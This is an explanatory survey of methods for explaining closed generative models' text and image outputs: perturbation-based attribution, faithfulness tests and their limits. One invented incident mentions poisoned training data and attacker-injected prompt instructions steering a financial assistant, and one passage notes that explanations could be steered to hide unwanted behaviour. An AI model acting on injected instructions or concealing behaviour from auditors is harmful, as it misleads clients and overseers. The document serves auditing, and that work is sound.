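# Explaining AI-generated text and images without access to the model that made them

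## What can be asked about an output when the model is closed

Generative AI systems produce text, images and other media in response to a request, usually a written prompt. The most powerful systems run on their owners' computers, and the public can only send them requests and read the replies. Explaining an output then means giving a reason for it without seeing the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer).

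A user who asks a commercial language model to summarise a news report may want to know why the summary keeps some details and generalises others. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the summary repeats the phrase "further skeletal remains" almost word for word but replaces the M54, a British road, with "motorway". The paper's method scores each phrase of the source by its effect on the output, and the high-scoring phrases suggested that the model had paraphrased one passage closely and generalised another. This partly answers the user's question, but it does not show whether a hidden instruction asked for plain wording, whether a second run would have kept the road's name, or what happened inside the model when it wrote "motorway".

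### From prompt to output

Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, defines a generative model as a learned probability distribution from which one can draw samples, given an input. Here, "generator" means such a model or the whole system around it, and "artifact" means the finished text or image. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, "encoded" might consist of "en", "code" and "d". At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, describe two common controls on the draw. Temperature rescales the probabilities, and top-p sampling limits the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold p.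 Many image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many small steps guided by the prompt. In both cases the artifact depends on the prompt and on random choices that the user does not see.

Setting the temperature to zero often fails to make outputs repeatable, even though the software then always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that a thousand runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, produced 80 different completions. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The completions differed because the server processes many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch changes the order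 in which the hardware adds up numbers, and rounding then makes the sums differ slightly. With software that kept the order fixed, all thousand completions matched.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces similar differences to the number and version of the graphics processors. It finds the problem worst in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can change the whole chain of thought that follows. Customers of commercial services control none of this, and sometimes they cannot set the temperature either. According to OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, the temperature and top-p settings have no effect on Claude Opus 4.7.

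### What each level of access adds

Someone who has an output but no record of how it was made can study its wording or pixels and propose a prompt and a model that could have produced it. Many prompts could have produced the same output, so the proposal remains a hypothesis.

A user who also has the prompt can compare it with the output and notice, for example, that "motorway" in the summary corresponds to the M54 in the report. But one run does not show whether the word would have appeared without that line of the report. The user's prompt is also not always the whole input. A company that deploys a model may add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the user does not see, and documents that its software retrieves at the time of the request.

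With black-box access, an explainer can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see weights, gradients or activations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Repeated queries allow the explainer to run experiments. The basic experiment is a perturbation, a deliberate change to the input to see how the output changes. In an example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a model reads a short biography of Beyoncé and is asked where she was born. Given the full text, it answers that she was born and raised in Houston. Given only the first sentence, which describes her profession, it answers that the information is not in the context, so the removed text evidently affected the original answer.

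Such experiments assume that the same generator answers every query, and an outsider often cannot check this. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, point out that a provider may update a model silently or route requests between models. They advise investigators to keep transcripts, timestamps and the interface version, and they list proving which model version answered as an open problem.

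Some services return the probabilities of tokens along with the words, which can reveal effects that the words alone would not show. For example, deleting a sentence from the source text may leave a summary's wording unchanged but make that wording less probable. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that log-probabilities (the logarithms of these probabilities) reduce the variance of measurements. They also warn that an outsider can use them to work out a model's size and architecture, which gives a company a motive to withhold them. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* writes that no reasoning model since o1-preview has offered them. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, includes the error message users get when they request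 them from GPT-5 models, though one user there did get some from GPT-5.1. For many closed models, then, an explainer has to plan to work from the text alone.

Someone with full access to a model's weights and activations can observe the computation and intervene in it, for instance by switching off one component and rerunning the same prompt, but access alone does not explain the output. Dobriban observes that the networks' complexity makes the internal information hard to use, and so concentrates on methods that need only inputs and outputs.

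The literature often groups these levels into black, grey and white boxes, but "grey" has no settled meaning. Dobriban uses it for access to token probabilities along with the output. Charnock and colleagues also include limited access to activations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for a firm that deploys someone else's model and has the logs, system prompts and retrieved documents but not the weights. Stating what the explainer has is safer than relying on the label.

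One paper uses an invented incident to show how much an explanation depends on access. A financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document in the retrieval store, instructions that an attacker slipped into a prompt, or a model update. The company that built the model can test the training data. The financial firm can trace logs and documents but cannot look inside the model. An outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs and has to reason from behavior and from imitations of the system, so its conclusion about the same event is less certain.

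### Three questions in one word

Even with the access settled, "why does the summary have 'motorway'?" runs together questions that call for different evidence.

A user can ask which parts of the input affected the output. If a summary contains the word "motorway", for example, the user can delete the source sentence that names the M54, ask for the summary again, and check whether the word disappears. The answer is usually an attribution score, a number for how much one part of the input affected the output under a stated set of perturbations. The perturbations need to be stated because deleting the sentence may give a different score from replacing "M54" with the name of a country lane.

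One can instead ask what process could have produced the artifact. The system prompt may have included an instruction to write for readers who do not know British roads, the text may have come from a different model, or a human editor may have changed it afterwards. One can ask this even when the prompt is lost and the generator is unknown, and the answer is a hypothesis about the artifact's origins.

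The user may instead want to know what the model computed. It could have used a stored association between the M54 and motorways, or it could have derived the word from the surrounding talk of junctions and carriageways, with little use of the road's name. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that attribution methods identify which inputs matter but not the computation that links them to the output. They add that two models with identical input-output behavior may carry out radically different computations. If they are right, queries alone cannot establish what the model computed, however many the user makes, but they can rule out some explanations. For example, if the model writes "motorway" just as often when the road's name is removed, the name was not necessary to produce the word.

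### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. The usual source for this distinction is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which drew on earlier uses of the terms. The paper illustrates the danger with a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because it could lead the judge to rely on reasons the model never used.

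They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations improve people's decisions does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers whose highlights look sensible and would make better decisions, but the highlights would not show how the model decided.

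It is harder to say what to measure instead. Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard definition of faithfulness, only tests that rest on unstated assumptions. A common test, erasure, deletes the words that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the model's decision changes. Another checks whether a simplified imitation of the model reaches the same decisions as the original. This second test rests on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which Barez and colleagues deny. A high score on it therefore shows that the two models behave alike, but showing that they reason alike requires a separate argument.

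Jacovi and Goldberg expected strict faithfulness to remain unattainable because every explanation simplifies, so they proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the distinction and the graded view, and requires that a check be able to refute an explanation as well as support it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds a separate quality, utility, which is whether an explanation helps a person reach a goal, and the random-punctuation system would score well on it.

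### Methods built for classifiers

The best-known black-box explanation methods predate today's generators and were built mainly for classifiers, models that choose among fixed labels such as "flu" and "not flu". *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain one prediction, LIME makes many altered copies of the input with random words missing or random patches of the image grayed out. It gets the classifier's probability for one chosen label on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to these probabilities, counting copies close to the original input more heavily, and the weights in that sum are the attribution scores. The sum is a surrogate model, a simpler model that people read in place of the one it imitates. With several labels, LIME explains each one separately.

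LIME exposed a fault in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged the method's limits. For example, image patches can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because every patch has the same tone.

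A year later Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods share one form:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₘzₘ

Each z is 1 if a part of the input is present and 0 if it is absent, each φ is that part's score, and φ₀ is the starting value with every part absent. Their own method, SHAP, uses Shapley values as the scores. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together, and here it averages what a part contributes over every order in which the parts could be added.

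An example from Naudot and colleagues shows why the averaging is needed. Suppose the output is worth 1 when words a and b are both present and 0 otherwise. Deleting either word alone lowers the value from 1 to 0, so one-at-a-time deletion gives each word a score of 1, and the scores add up to 2 instead of 1. The Shapley value gives each word one half. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once: the scores add up to the prediction, absent parts score zero, and a part's score never falls when its contribution rises or stays the same. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, the proof leaves open how to value an input with parts missing, and that choice affects the scores.

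### Why generators are harder

A classifier gives a label's probability as the number to explain, but a summary comes with no such number. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use what they call a scalarizer, a function that turns a generated text into one number, usually its similarity to the original output. The scores given to parts of the input explain that number, so a different measure of similarity may rank those parts differently. If the summary lost the word "motorway", for example, a measure of overall meaning might barely change. Explaining each output token separately avoids the problem, but then every phrase of the input has as many scores as the summary has tokens, and the reader must pick which to look at. Images also require a choice of similarity measure, since two images of the same scene can differ in nearly every pixel.

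Longer inputs are more expensive to explain. Computing exact Shapley values requires an output for every subset of the input, which means more than a million queries for a report of 20 sentences. LIME needs only a sample of the subsets, but the tests in the LIME paper used 5,000 samples for one explanation. That took under three seconds with a small classifier on a laptop. Five thousand calls to a commercial language model, each with a long document attached, would cost far more.

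The Shapley guarantee that the scores add up depends on each subset of the input having one fixed value, because the calculation adds that value in one place and subtracts it in another, and the two must cancel. Naudot and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails when the generator produces a new output each time. Storing the first output for each subset and reusing it makes the scores add up again, but only for the outputs that happened to be generated.

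Random variation between runs can also be mistaken for the effect of changing the prompt. In the Feynman experiment, the most common completion appeared 78 times in a thousand, so two runs of the identical prompt would match less than 8% of the time. If someone had deleted a word from the prompt between two such runs and the output had changed from "Queens, New York" to "New York City", the deletion would have looked like the cause. Distinguishing the effect of the deletion from chance requires repeated runs of both the original and the altered prompt, which multiplies an already large number of queries.

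## Attributing generated text to parts of the input

LIME and SHAP need a numerical output, but a closed language model returns text, and its owner charges for every output. Monteiro Paes and colleagues built MExGen, the method behind the motorway example, to address both problems. It can work from the generated text alone, without token probabilities, and the number of queries it needs grows only in proportion to the number of pieces it scores.

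### From a document to scored phrases

The explainer takes an input and the output to explain, and splits the context, the document the model worked from, into units: paragraphs, sentences, phrases or words. A grammatical parser finds the phrases, which had at most ten words in the experiments. The user can exempt parts of the input, such as punctuation, a system prompt or the question about the document. Those parts stay in place throughout and receive no score.

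The software then drops one or more units and sends the shortened input to the model. A scalarizer compares the new output with the original and gives it a numerical score. In the Beyoncé example, an answer identical to the original scores 1. Without the words "and raised", the model answers that she was born in Houston, which scores 0.4. A reply that the information is not in the context scores 0.01.

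An attribution algorithm turns many such numbers into one score per unit. MExGen then splits the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words and repeats the process, leaving the other sentences whole. In the experiments, MExGen split the top quarter of the sentences when explaining summaries by the larger models. For a report of 20 sentences with five phrases each, scoring every phrase would mean scoring 100 units, but splitting only the top five sentences leaves 15 sentences and 25 phrases, or 40 units. However, an important phrase inside a low-scoring sentence never gets its own score.

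### Three ways to compute the scores

Write S(D) for the scalarizer's number when the explainer drops the set of units D, and S(∅) for the number when nothing is missing. The simplest algorithm, leave-one-out, drops each unit alone:

score(s) = S(∅) − S({s})

This takes d queries for d units, plus the original output. The 40 units above take 40 queries, after the 20 used to score the sentences.

C-LIME is a version of LIME with tighter limits. It drops random small sets of units, at most two or three at a time, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Each shortened input i has a list zᵢ of ones and zeros, one for each unit that is present or missing, and the algorithm chooses the weights w that minimise

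Σᵢ πᵢ (w · zᵢ − Sᵢ)²

where Sᵢ is the scalarizer's number for input i and πᵢ is how heavily that input counts. The fitted weights are the scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues set πᵢ so that inputs with one unit missing count as much in total as inputs with two missing, and so on. They used five to ten queries per unit, so 40 units need 200 to 400. LIME by default uses thousands, however short the text.

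The Shapley value compares the output with and without a unit for every set A of other units that could be missing at the same time:

score(s) = (1/d) Σ_A [S(A) − S(A ∪ {s})] / C(d−1, |A|)

Here |A| is the number of units in A, and C(d−1, |A|) is the number of sets of that size, so every set size has equal total weight. The exact calculation needs 2ᵈ outputs, or more than a trillion for 40 units. MExGen uses a local version, L-SHAP, which varies only the unit's near neighbours. With one neighbour on each side, it needs about four outputs per unit.

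Suppose a news report says in two separate sentences that the M54 is closed. A user asks which road is closed, and the model answers "the M54". Either sentence alone is enough to produce that answer. Let the scalarizer return 1 if the answer stays the same and 0 if it changes.

| Sentences dropped | Answer | S |
|---|---|---|
| neither | the M54 | 1 |
| first only | the M54 | 1 |
| second only | the M54 | 1 |
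| both | not in the report | 0 |

Leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 1 − 1 = 0, although the answer came from them. Dropping the first sentence leaves S unchanged when the second is present, but lowers it from 1 to 0 when the second is missing. The Shapley value averages these two decreases, 0 and 1, so the first sentence gets 0.5, and by symmetry so does the second. C-LIME's regression also gives each sentence 0.5 if it includes a constant term and the sample contains the case with both sentences missing.

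But L-SHAP can make the same mistake as leave-one-out. News reports often state a fact at the top and again near the end. If neither sentence is in the other's neighbourhood, L-SHAP never drops both at once, so it gives both a score of 0.

Shapley scores can also be identical in cases that leave-one-out distinguishes. Each Shapley value is one half both in the earlier example, where both words were needed, and here, where either sentence is enough. Leave-one-out gives each part a score of 1 when both are needed and 0 when either is enough. A user therefore can't tell from the Shapley scores alone whether deleting one sentence would change the answer.

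### Turning text into a number

If the service returns token probabilities, MExGen can skip writing new text. It sends the shortened input together with the original output and measures how probable the original words still are. For an original output of ℓ tokens y₁ to y_ℓ and a shortened input x, the number is the average log-probability:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

A service that lists only the few most probable tokens at each position may not be enough for attribution, because deleting part of the input can push the words of the original output off the list.

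With text-only access, MExGen has to compare the original output with the new one as texts. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried five scalarizers for this. One turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the angle between the two lists. BERTScore compares embeddings of individual tokens, pairing each token in one text with its closest match in the other. Two more use a small auxiliary language model to measure the probability of the original output given the new one. The last uses a model trained to predict whether one text logically implies another.

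The choice of scalarizer affects which parts of the document rank highest. For summaries by DistilBART, a small summarisation model, the team compared the C-LIME scores from each scalarizer by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The text-only scalarizers had correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 with one another, but only 0.43 to 0.58 with log-probability. BERTScore and the embedding measure were the closest to log-probability. On question answering with another model, Flan-T5-Large, the correlations with log-probability fell to 0.37 to 0.39. An explainer who has only text therefore gets a noticeably different ranking from the one that probabilities would give. One likely reason is that many deletions leave the output's wording unchanged, so a text-only scalarizer gives them all the same score, while the probabilities still change slightly.

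The models in these experiments took the most probable token at every step, and the team also fixed the random seed for two of them, so one output per shortened input was reasonable. With ordinary sampling, each shortened input would need repeated runs, which would multiply all the query counts above.

### How well the scores predict deletions

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested faithfulness by deletion. They ranked the units by score, allowing for length, and removed them from the top down until at least 20% of the document's tokens were gone. At each step they measured how much the output had changed from the original. With a good ranking, the output changes early, so the area under the curve of these measurements is larger. They compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP for long texts that divides the input into spans of tokens, and gave PartitionSHAP at least as many queries.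 XSUM and CNN/DM are collections of news articles for summarising, and SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

| Data | Model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| XSUM | Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| CNN/DM | DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
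| CNN/DM | Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| CNN/DM | Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

The areas are comparable only within a row. MExGen did better in seven of the eight rows, and its widest lead was 57.0 against 38.5, for Llama-3 on SQuAD. PartitionSHAP did better with Flan-UL2 on CNN/DM, perhaps because it drops larger chunks at once and so finds combinations that matter only when a lot of the input is missing. Leave-one-out was never far behind the algorithms that need more computation. On these tasks, the kind of redundancy shown in the two-sentence example seems to have been uncommon or to have done little harm.

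MExGen and the test used to evaluate it both delete units of the input and measure how the output changes. A high score therefore means that the ranking predicts the effect of deletions, including combined deletions that the algorithm may not have tried, but it is not separate evidence about how the model used the text. Rankings also tend to score best when the test measures change with the same scalarizer that produced them. Rankings based on log-probability depended least on that match, and the paper recommends them wherever a service supplies the probabilities.

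Asking the model to explain itself takes less computation than these methods. The team gave two models the article and their own summary, numbered the units, and asked them to list the most important ones in order. On CNN/DM, with log-probability as the measure, the ranking from Granite-3.3, a model with 8 billion parameters, scored 7.1, against 16.9 to 17.4 for MExGen. With a text-only measure, the gap shrank to 8.9 against 11.0 to 11.9. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, did better on the same articles, tying with leave-one-out at 13.5, against a MExGen range of 13.5 to 14.1. On XSUM it trailed, with 10.5 against at least 12.3. Earlier studies of classification also found that self-explanations can be less faithful than attribution scores, but DeepSeek-V3's near-tie on CNN/DM suggests that the gap may not persist in stronger models.

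Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed highlighted articles to 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company and asked which highlighting better explained how DistilBART had written its summary. The participants chose BERTScore over log-probability by 57% to 35%, and they preferred it by 64% to 31%. They judged C-LIME more faithful than L-SHAP, although the two score almost the same on the deletion test. Monteiro Paes and colleagues infer that having access only to the model's text may in some cases lose nothing. That reading is generous, because log-probability did better than BERTScore on the deletion test, and the participants could see the highlights but not what the model did. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, the participants' choices measure plausibility, and the researchers acknowledge as a limitation that the study records perceptions.

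### Other ways to spend the queries

MExGen queries the model with versions of a single input that have parts deleted, and usually takes one output from each version. Four other methods differ from it in how they perturb the input, how they compare outputs, which queries they send, or when they send them.

Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, score each word of a short prompt by its effect on the output. Their method removes or replaces words and measures how much each output changes with a Wasserstein distance. This is the least total distance that the words of one text would have to move to become the words of the other, in a space where similar words lie close together ("motorway" is near "road" and far from "banana"). The same kind of distance, δⱼ, measures how much altered prompt j differs from the original. A weighted linear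 regression, as in LIME, then gives each word its score. Each altered prompt has weight exp(−(δⱼ/σ)²) in the regression, where σ sets how quickly the weight falls as δⱼ grows. A version for images follows the same steps.

Measuring how much the prompt and the output each change keeps a trivial rewording of the output from counting for much and a drastic edit of the prompt from dominating the fit. There is little evidence that the scores are right, though. On the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", the regression used 32 altered prompts and accounted for about 70% of the variation in the outputs of three models. But that prompt has six words and so only 64 subsets, few enough for an explainer to run them all. When a single token was added to the end of a prompt, the sets of important words before and after had an average overlap of 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.45 for the other two models,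 where 1 means identical sets.

Dehghani and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.994 as a faithfulness result. They marked in advance which words in each prompt ought to matter, measured how well the scores picked out those words for each model, and correlated the results with the three models' published benchmark accuracy. This does not test whether the highlighted words drove any output. With only three data points, a high correlation can easily arise by chance, and even a solid one would mean only that more accurate models respond to the words that people expect.

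Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, deal with randomness directly. They replace a token with one of its nearest neighbours in meaning and collect many outputs for both the original and the altered prompt. The method then checks whether outputs differ more between the two prompts than within each:

E = 2A − B − C

A is the average distance between an output of the original prompt and an output of the altered one, and B and C are the average distances within each group of outputs. The method gives every token an effect size and a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the swap had no effect. In an example with a patient's history, the method highlighted five words, but none of their effects was statistically significant, which a heat map without p-values would not have shown.

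Rauba and colleagues take the high p-values as a sign that the model is stable, but too few samples would also produce them. They average p-values over several swaps to get the final p-value for a word, which loses the usual guarantee of at most 5% false alarms. The method also needs many queries. A prompt of 50 tokens, with three neighbours for each token and 20 outputs for each swap, would take about 3,000. Rauba and colleagues don't compare the method with others on a benchmark because they regard the task as new. Swaps and deletions also test different things, since replacing "M54" with "M6" tests whether it matters which road the report names, while deleting "M54" tests whether naming a road matters at all.

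Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, choose each query based on the results of earlier ones, which helps when the number of queries is limited. The term "multi-armed bandit" refers to a gambler choosing between slot machines without knowing how much each pays out. Their method keeps an estimate of each sentence's contribution and of how uncertain that estimate is. In each round, it randomly draws a plausible value for each contribution, queries the model with only the sentences whose values are positive, and updates the estimates. It therefore tests sentences that look useful more often, while the random draws lead it to retest uncertain ones.

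The bandit method matched the quality of other methods with up to 30% fewer queries. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several passages, Pan and colleagues removed the top-ranked sentence and measured how similar the new answer was to the old one. Lower similarity means the method chose a more influential sentence. After 20 queries, the bandit method scored 0.525 and SHAP 0.668. After 60, the scores were close, at 0.511 and 0.527. In a separate check on 200 questions, human annotators had marked the top-ranked sentence as supporting the answer in 78% of cases for the bandit method and 68% for SHAP. On news summaries, the two methods performed almost equally well. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the bandit search can settle too early on a poor set of sentences. It also needs token log-probabilities, so it can't be used with many closed models.

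The last design does its querying and training before anyone asks for an explanation. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains a surrogate model on outputs collected from the target model. The surrogate assigns each pairing of prompt and response an "energy", which is low when the two fit together. It learns this by contrasting real pairings with false ones, which either match fragments of one prompt with fragments of another prompt's response or use answers written by people or other models. A small second network then learns to pick out the prompt sentences that fit a chosen output sentence, with a penalty for picking many. After training, the method can explain a new output without querying the target model.

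Training the surrogate took 20,000 queries. LIME, at 1,000 queries per prompt, reaches that total after 20 prompts, so the surrogate saves queries for anyone who audits one model regularly. However, it predicts the effect of deleting parts of a prompt from what it learned on other prompts, without testing those deletions. An unannounced update to the target model could make its predictions out of date. Each surrogate is also specific to one kind of task.

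Rezaee and colleagues tested faithfulness on short biographies that a model had to write from a list of facts. They ran the model once with only the selected facts and once with only the rest, and measured how much better the first run preserved the target sentence. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap judged by logical implication was 0.108 with the surrogate, 0.131 with a black-box form of LIME and −0.244 with random selection. The surrogate trailed LIME by more on the other two measures, scoring 0.023 against 0.301 on similarity of meaning and 0.124 against 0.421 on log-probability. Simple matching of words between the facts and the biography scored 0.725 on log-probability, well above both, which suggests that the task is easy for any method that detects shared wording. The paper also reports that the surrogate beats the target models' own explanations, which is true for Llama, but Gemma-2-9B's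 ranking of its own inputs scored 0.289 on logical implication, against 0.228 for the surrogate.

Two methods can explain the same text very differently. In one example, someone asks why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and ends with "Explain like I'm five." The answer mentions a box of cookies. The surrogate method gave the closing instruction a weight of 0.82, while a GPT-4o model, asked to rate the same sentences, gave it zero and put most of the weight on the question. Both explanations are plausible, since the question set the topic and the instruction could account for the cookies. Deleting the instruction and rerunning the prompt several times would show whether the cookies depend on it.

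### Unnatural inputs and prior knowledge

All methods that delete text can leave behind text that nobody would write. If a report introduces a minister by name and the next sentence begins "She denied the charge", deleting the introduction removes a fact and leaves "She" with nobody to refer to. The output may change because the fact was important or because the remaining text is confusing, and the score does not distinguish between these causes.

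Monteiro Paes and colleagues masked words and had another language model fill the gaps with text that fitted the sentence, but they saw no measurable benefit over leaving the gaps empty. Rauba and colleagues use nearest-neighbour swaps, which keep the sentence intact, but they are answering a different question. Rezaee and colleagues can retrain the surrogate during development on the target model's responses to shortened prompts, which makes such prompts more familiar to the surrogate but no more natural for the target model.

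A model may also be able to answer without the context. Many models were trained on text about Beyoncé, so deleting the sentence about Houston might leave the answer unchanged. The sentence would then score close to zero whether the model ignored it or used it but could have answered without it. Users can check for this by sending the question with no context. If the answer stays the same, low scores for the context are weak evidence that the model ignored it. Instructions can also help. In the paper's example, the model responds that the information is missing from the context instead of answering from memory.

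When Rezaee and colleagues removed the selected facts, the new biographies still scored 0.51 for Llama and 0.57 for Gemma on logical implication, which they attribute to the models' memory. Part of the score may instead come from the measure, which discards the verdict "neutral" and compares only implication with contradiction. A biography that leaves out a birthplace does not contradict the original, so its score need not fall near zero even if the model remembers nothing.

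A high score can also mislead. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews results showing that Shapley values, SHAP and LIME give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the quantity that a model predicts. Suppose one instrument records the temperature plus some electrical noise, and another records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second reading affects every prediction even though it carries no information about the temperature on its own. Similarly, a note in a document that marks paragraph two as out of date may change a model's answer without containing any part of that answer. Its high score would correctly reflect its influence, but a user would be wrong to take the score as a sign that the note supports the answer.

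### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better sampling cannot remove every problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2024) treats an explanation as evidence in a hypothesis test, in which someone uses attribution scores to decide between two competing claims about a model's behaviour. The theorems concern methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and linear means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. For even moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

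A loan model with a single input, income, shows how this can happen. Suppose the model predicts a 20% risk of default for an applicant who earns £40,000, and the baseline is 30%. Completeness then requires income's score to be −10 percentage points. The applicant wants to know whether earning £1,000 more would lower the predicted risk. Two models can share this prediction and baseline, yet just above £40,000 the predicted risk may fall in one and rise in the other. Income gets the same score in both, so the applicant can't use the score to tell the models apart. Completeness alone causes this problem when there is one input, and linearity extends the same kind of argument to models with many inputs. The two small text examples are similar, since both produce Shapley scores of one half each.

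The theorems don't apply to leave-one-out because it is not complete. In the closed-road example, its scores add up to 0 while the total effect is 1. C-LIME's fitted weights need not add up exactly either, and L-SHAP's scores are not guaranteed to when it ignores distant units. A method is not necessarily good just because the theorems don't apply to it. Leave-one-out reliably shows whether dropping one unit alone would change this output, but it doesn't show the effect of dropping several units together.

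It is more useful to settle the question before choosing the method. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a concrete task, simple brute-force querying can outperform SHAP. The applicant can submit the same application with £41,000 in the income box. A user who wonders whether "motorway" depends on the M54 can remove the road's name, run both versions 50 times each and count how often the word appears. Comparing the counts answers the question directly, with a known margin of error, and needs no rule for dividing credit among sentences. Attribution scores still help users decide where to look, since a long report has too many possible deletions to test each one properly.

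A developer could steer post-hoc explanations of this kind to hide unwanted behaviour, for instance by choosing perturbations that never trigger it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues reply that an outside party can compute the explanations and choose the queries itself, because the methods only require querying the model.

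## Attributing features of a generated image to words in the prompt

Suppose someone asks an image generator for "a respected doctor at the hospital" and gets a picture of a man. To find the word responsible, they can change the prompt and generate again, as with text, but images are harder to compare. Two runs of the same prompt can show different people in different rooms, so low similarity between two images is weak evidence that the changed word had an effect. Many studies therefore track one feature, such as an object, a style or the apparent sex of the person.

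### From images to a score

A second model, the detector, checks each image for the chosen feature. One image gives only a yes or a no, so the explainer generates many from the same prompt with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random noise a diffusion model starts from. The share of images with the feature estimates how probable the feature is, and a word's score is the difference between two shares:

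score(word) = P(feature | full prompt) − P(feature | prompt without the word)

The same idea works for video. *T2VAttack* (2025) defines a word's importance as how much a rating of the generated video changes when the word is missing.

A difference caused by the choice of seeds can be mistaken for the effect of a word. In a test that included counting objects, *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) found that the share of correct images ranged from 28.3% to 41.0% across five seeds. Running the full prompt on the best of those seeds and the shortened prompt on the worst could therefore produce a difference of almost 13 percentage points, even if the removed words had no effect. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) recommends using several seeds, and the same ones for every prompt in a comparison. This is easy with a model run on one's own computer. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*,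 Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) could use the seed only to make each call to the closed models GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 differ from the last, so chance differences have to average out over more images.

### The doctor and the hospital

In an early study of this kind, *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (2023), Lin, Monteiro Paes and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, now an old model. They replaced words in the prompt rather than deleting them, because deleting "doctor" would leave "a respected at the hospital". BERT, a language model that fills gaps in sentences, proposed substitutes such as "physician", "surgeon" and "official". Stable Diffusion made one image from each new prompt, and CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image, labelled the person male or female.

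Women appeared in 16.0% of the images for the original prompt, and men in the other 84.0%. When other words replaced "doctor", the share of men fell to 46.7%, which gives "doctor" a score of 0.840 − 0.467 = 0.373 toward men. The other scores are calculated the same way.

| Word replaced | Images of women | Score toward men | Images needed per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 53.3% | +0.373 | 22 |
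| respected | 26.7% | +0.107 | 230 |
| at | 20.0% | +0.040 | 1,400 |
| the | 20.0% | +0.040 | 1,400 |
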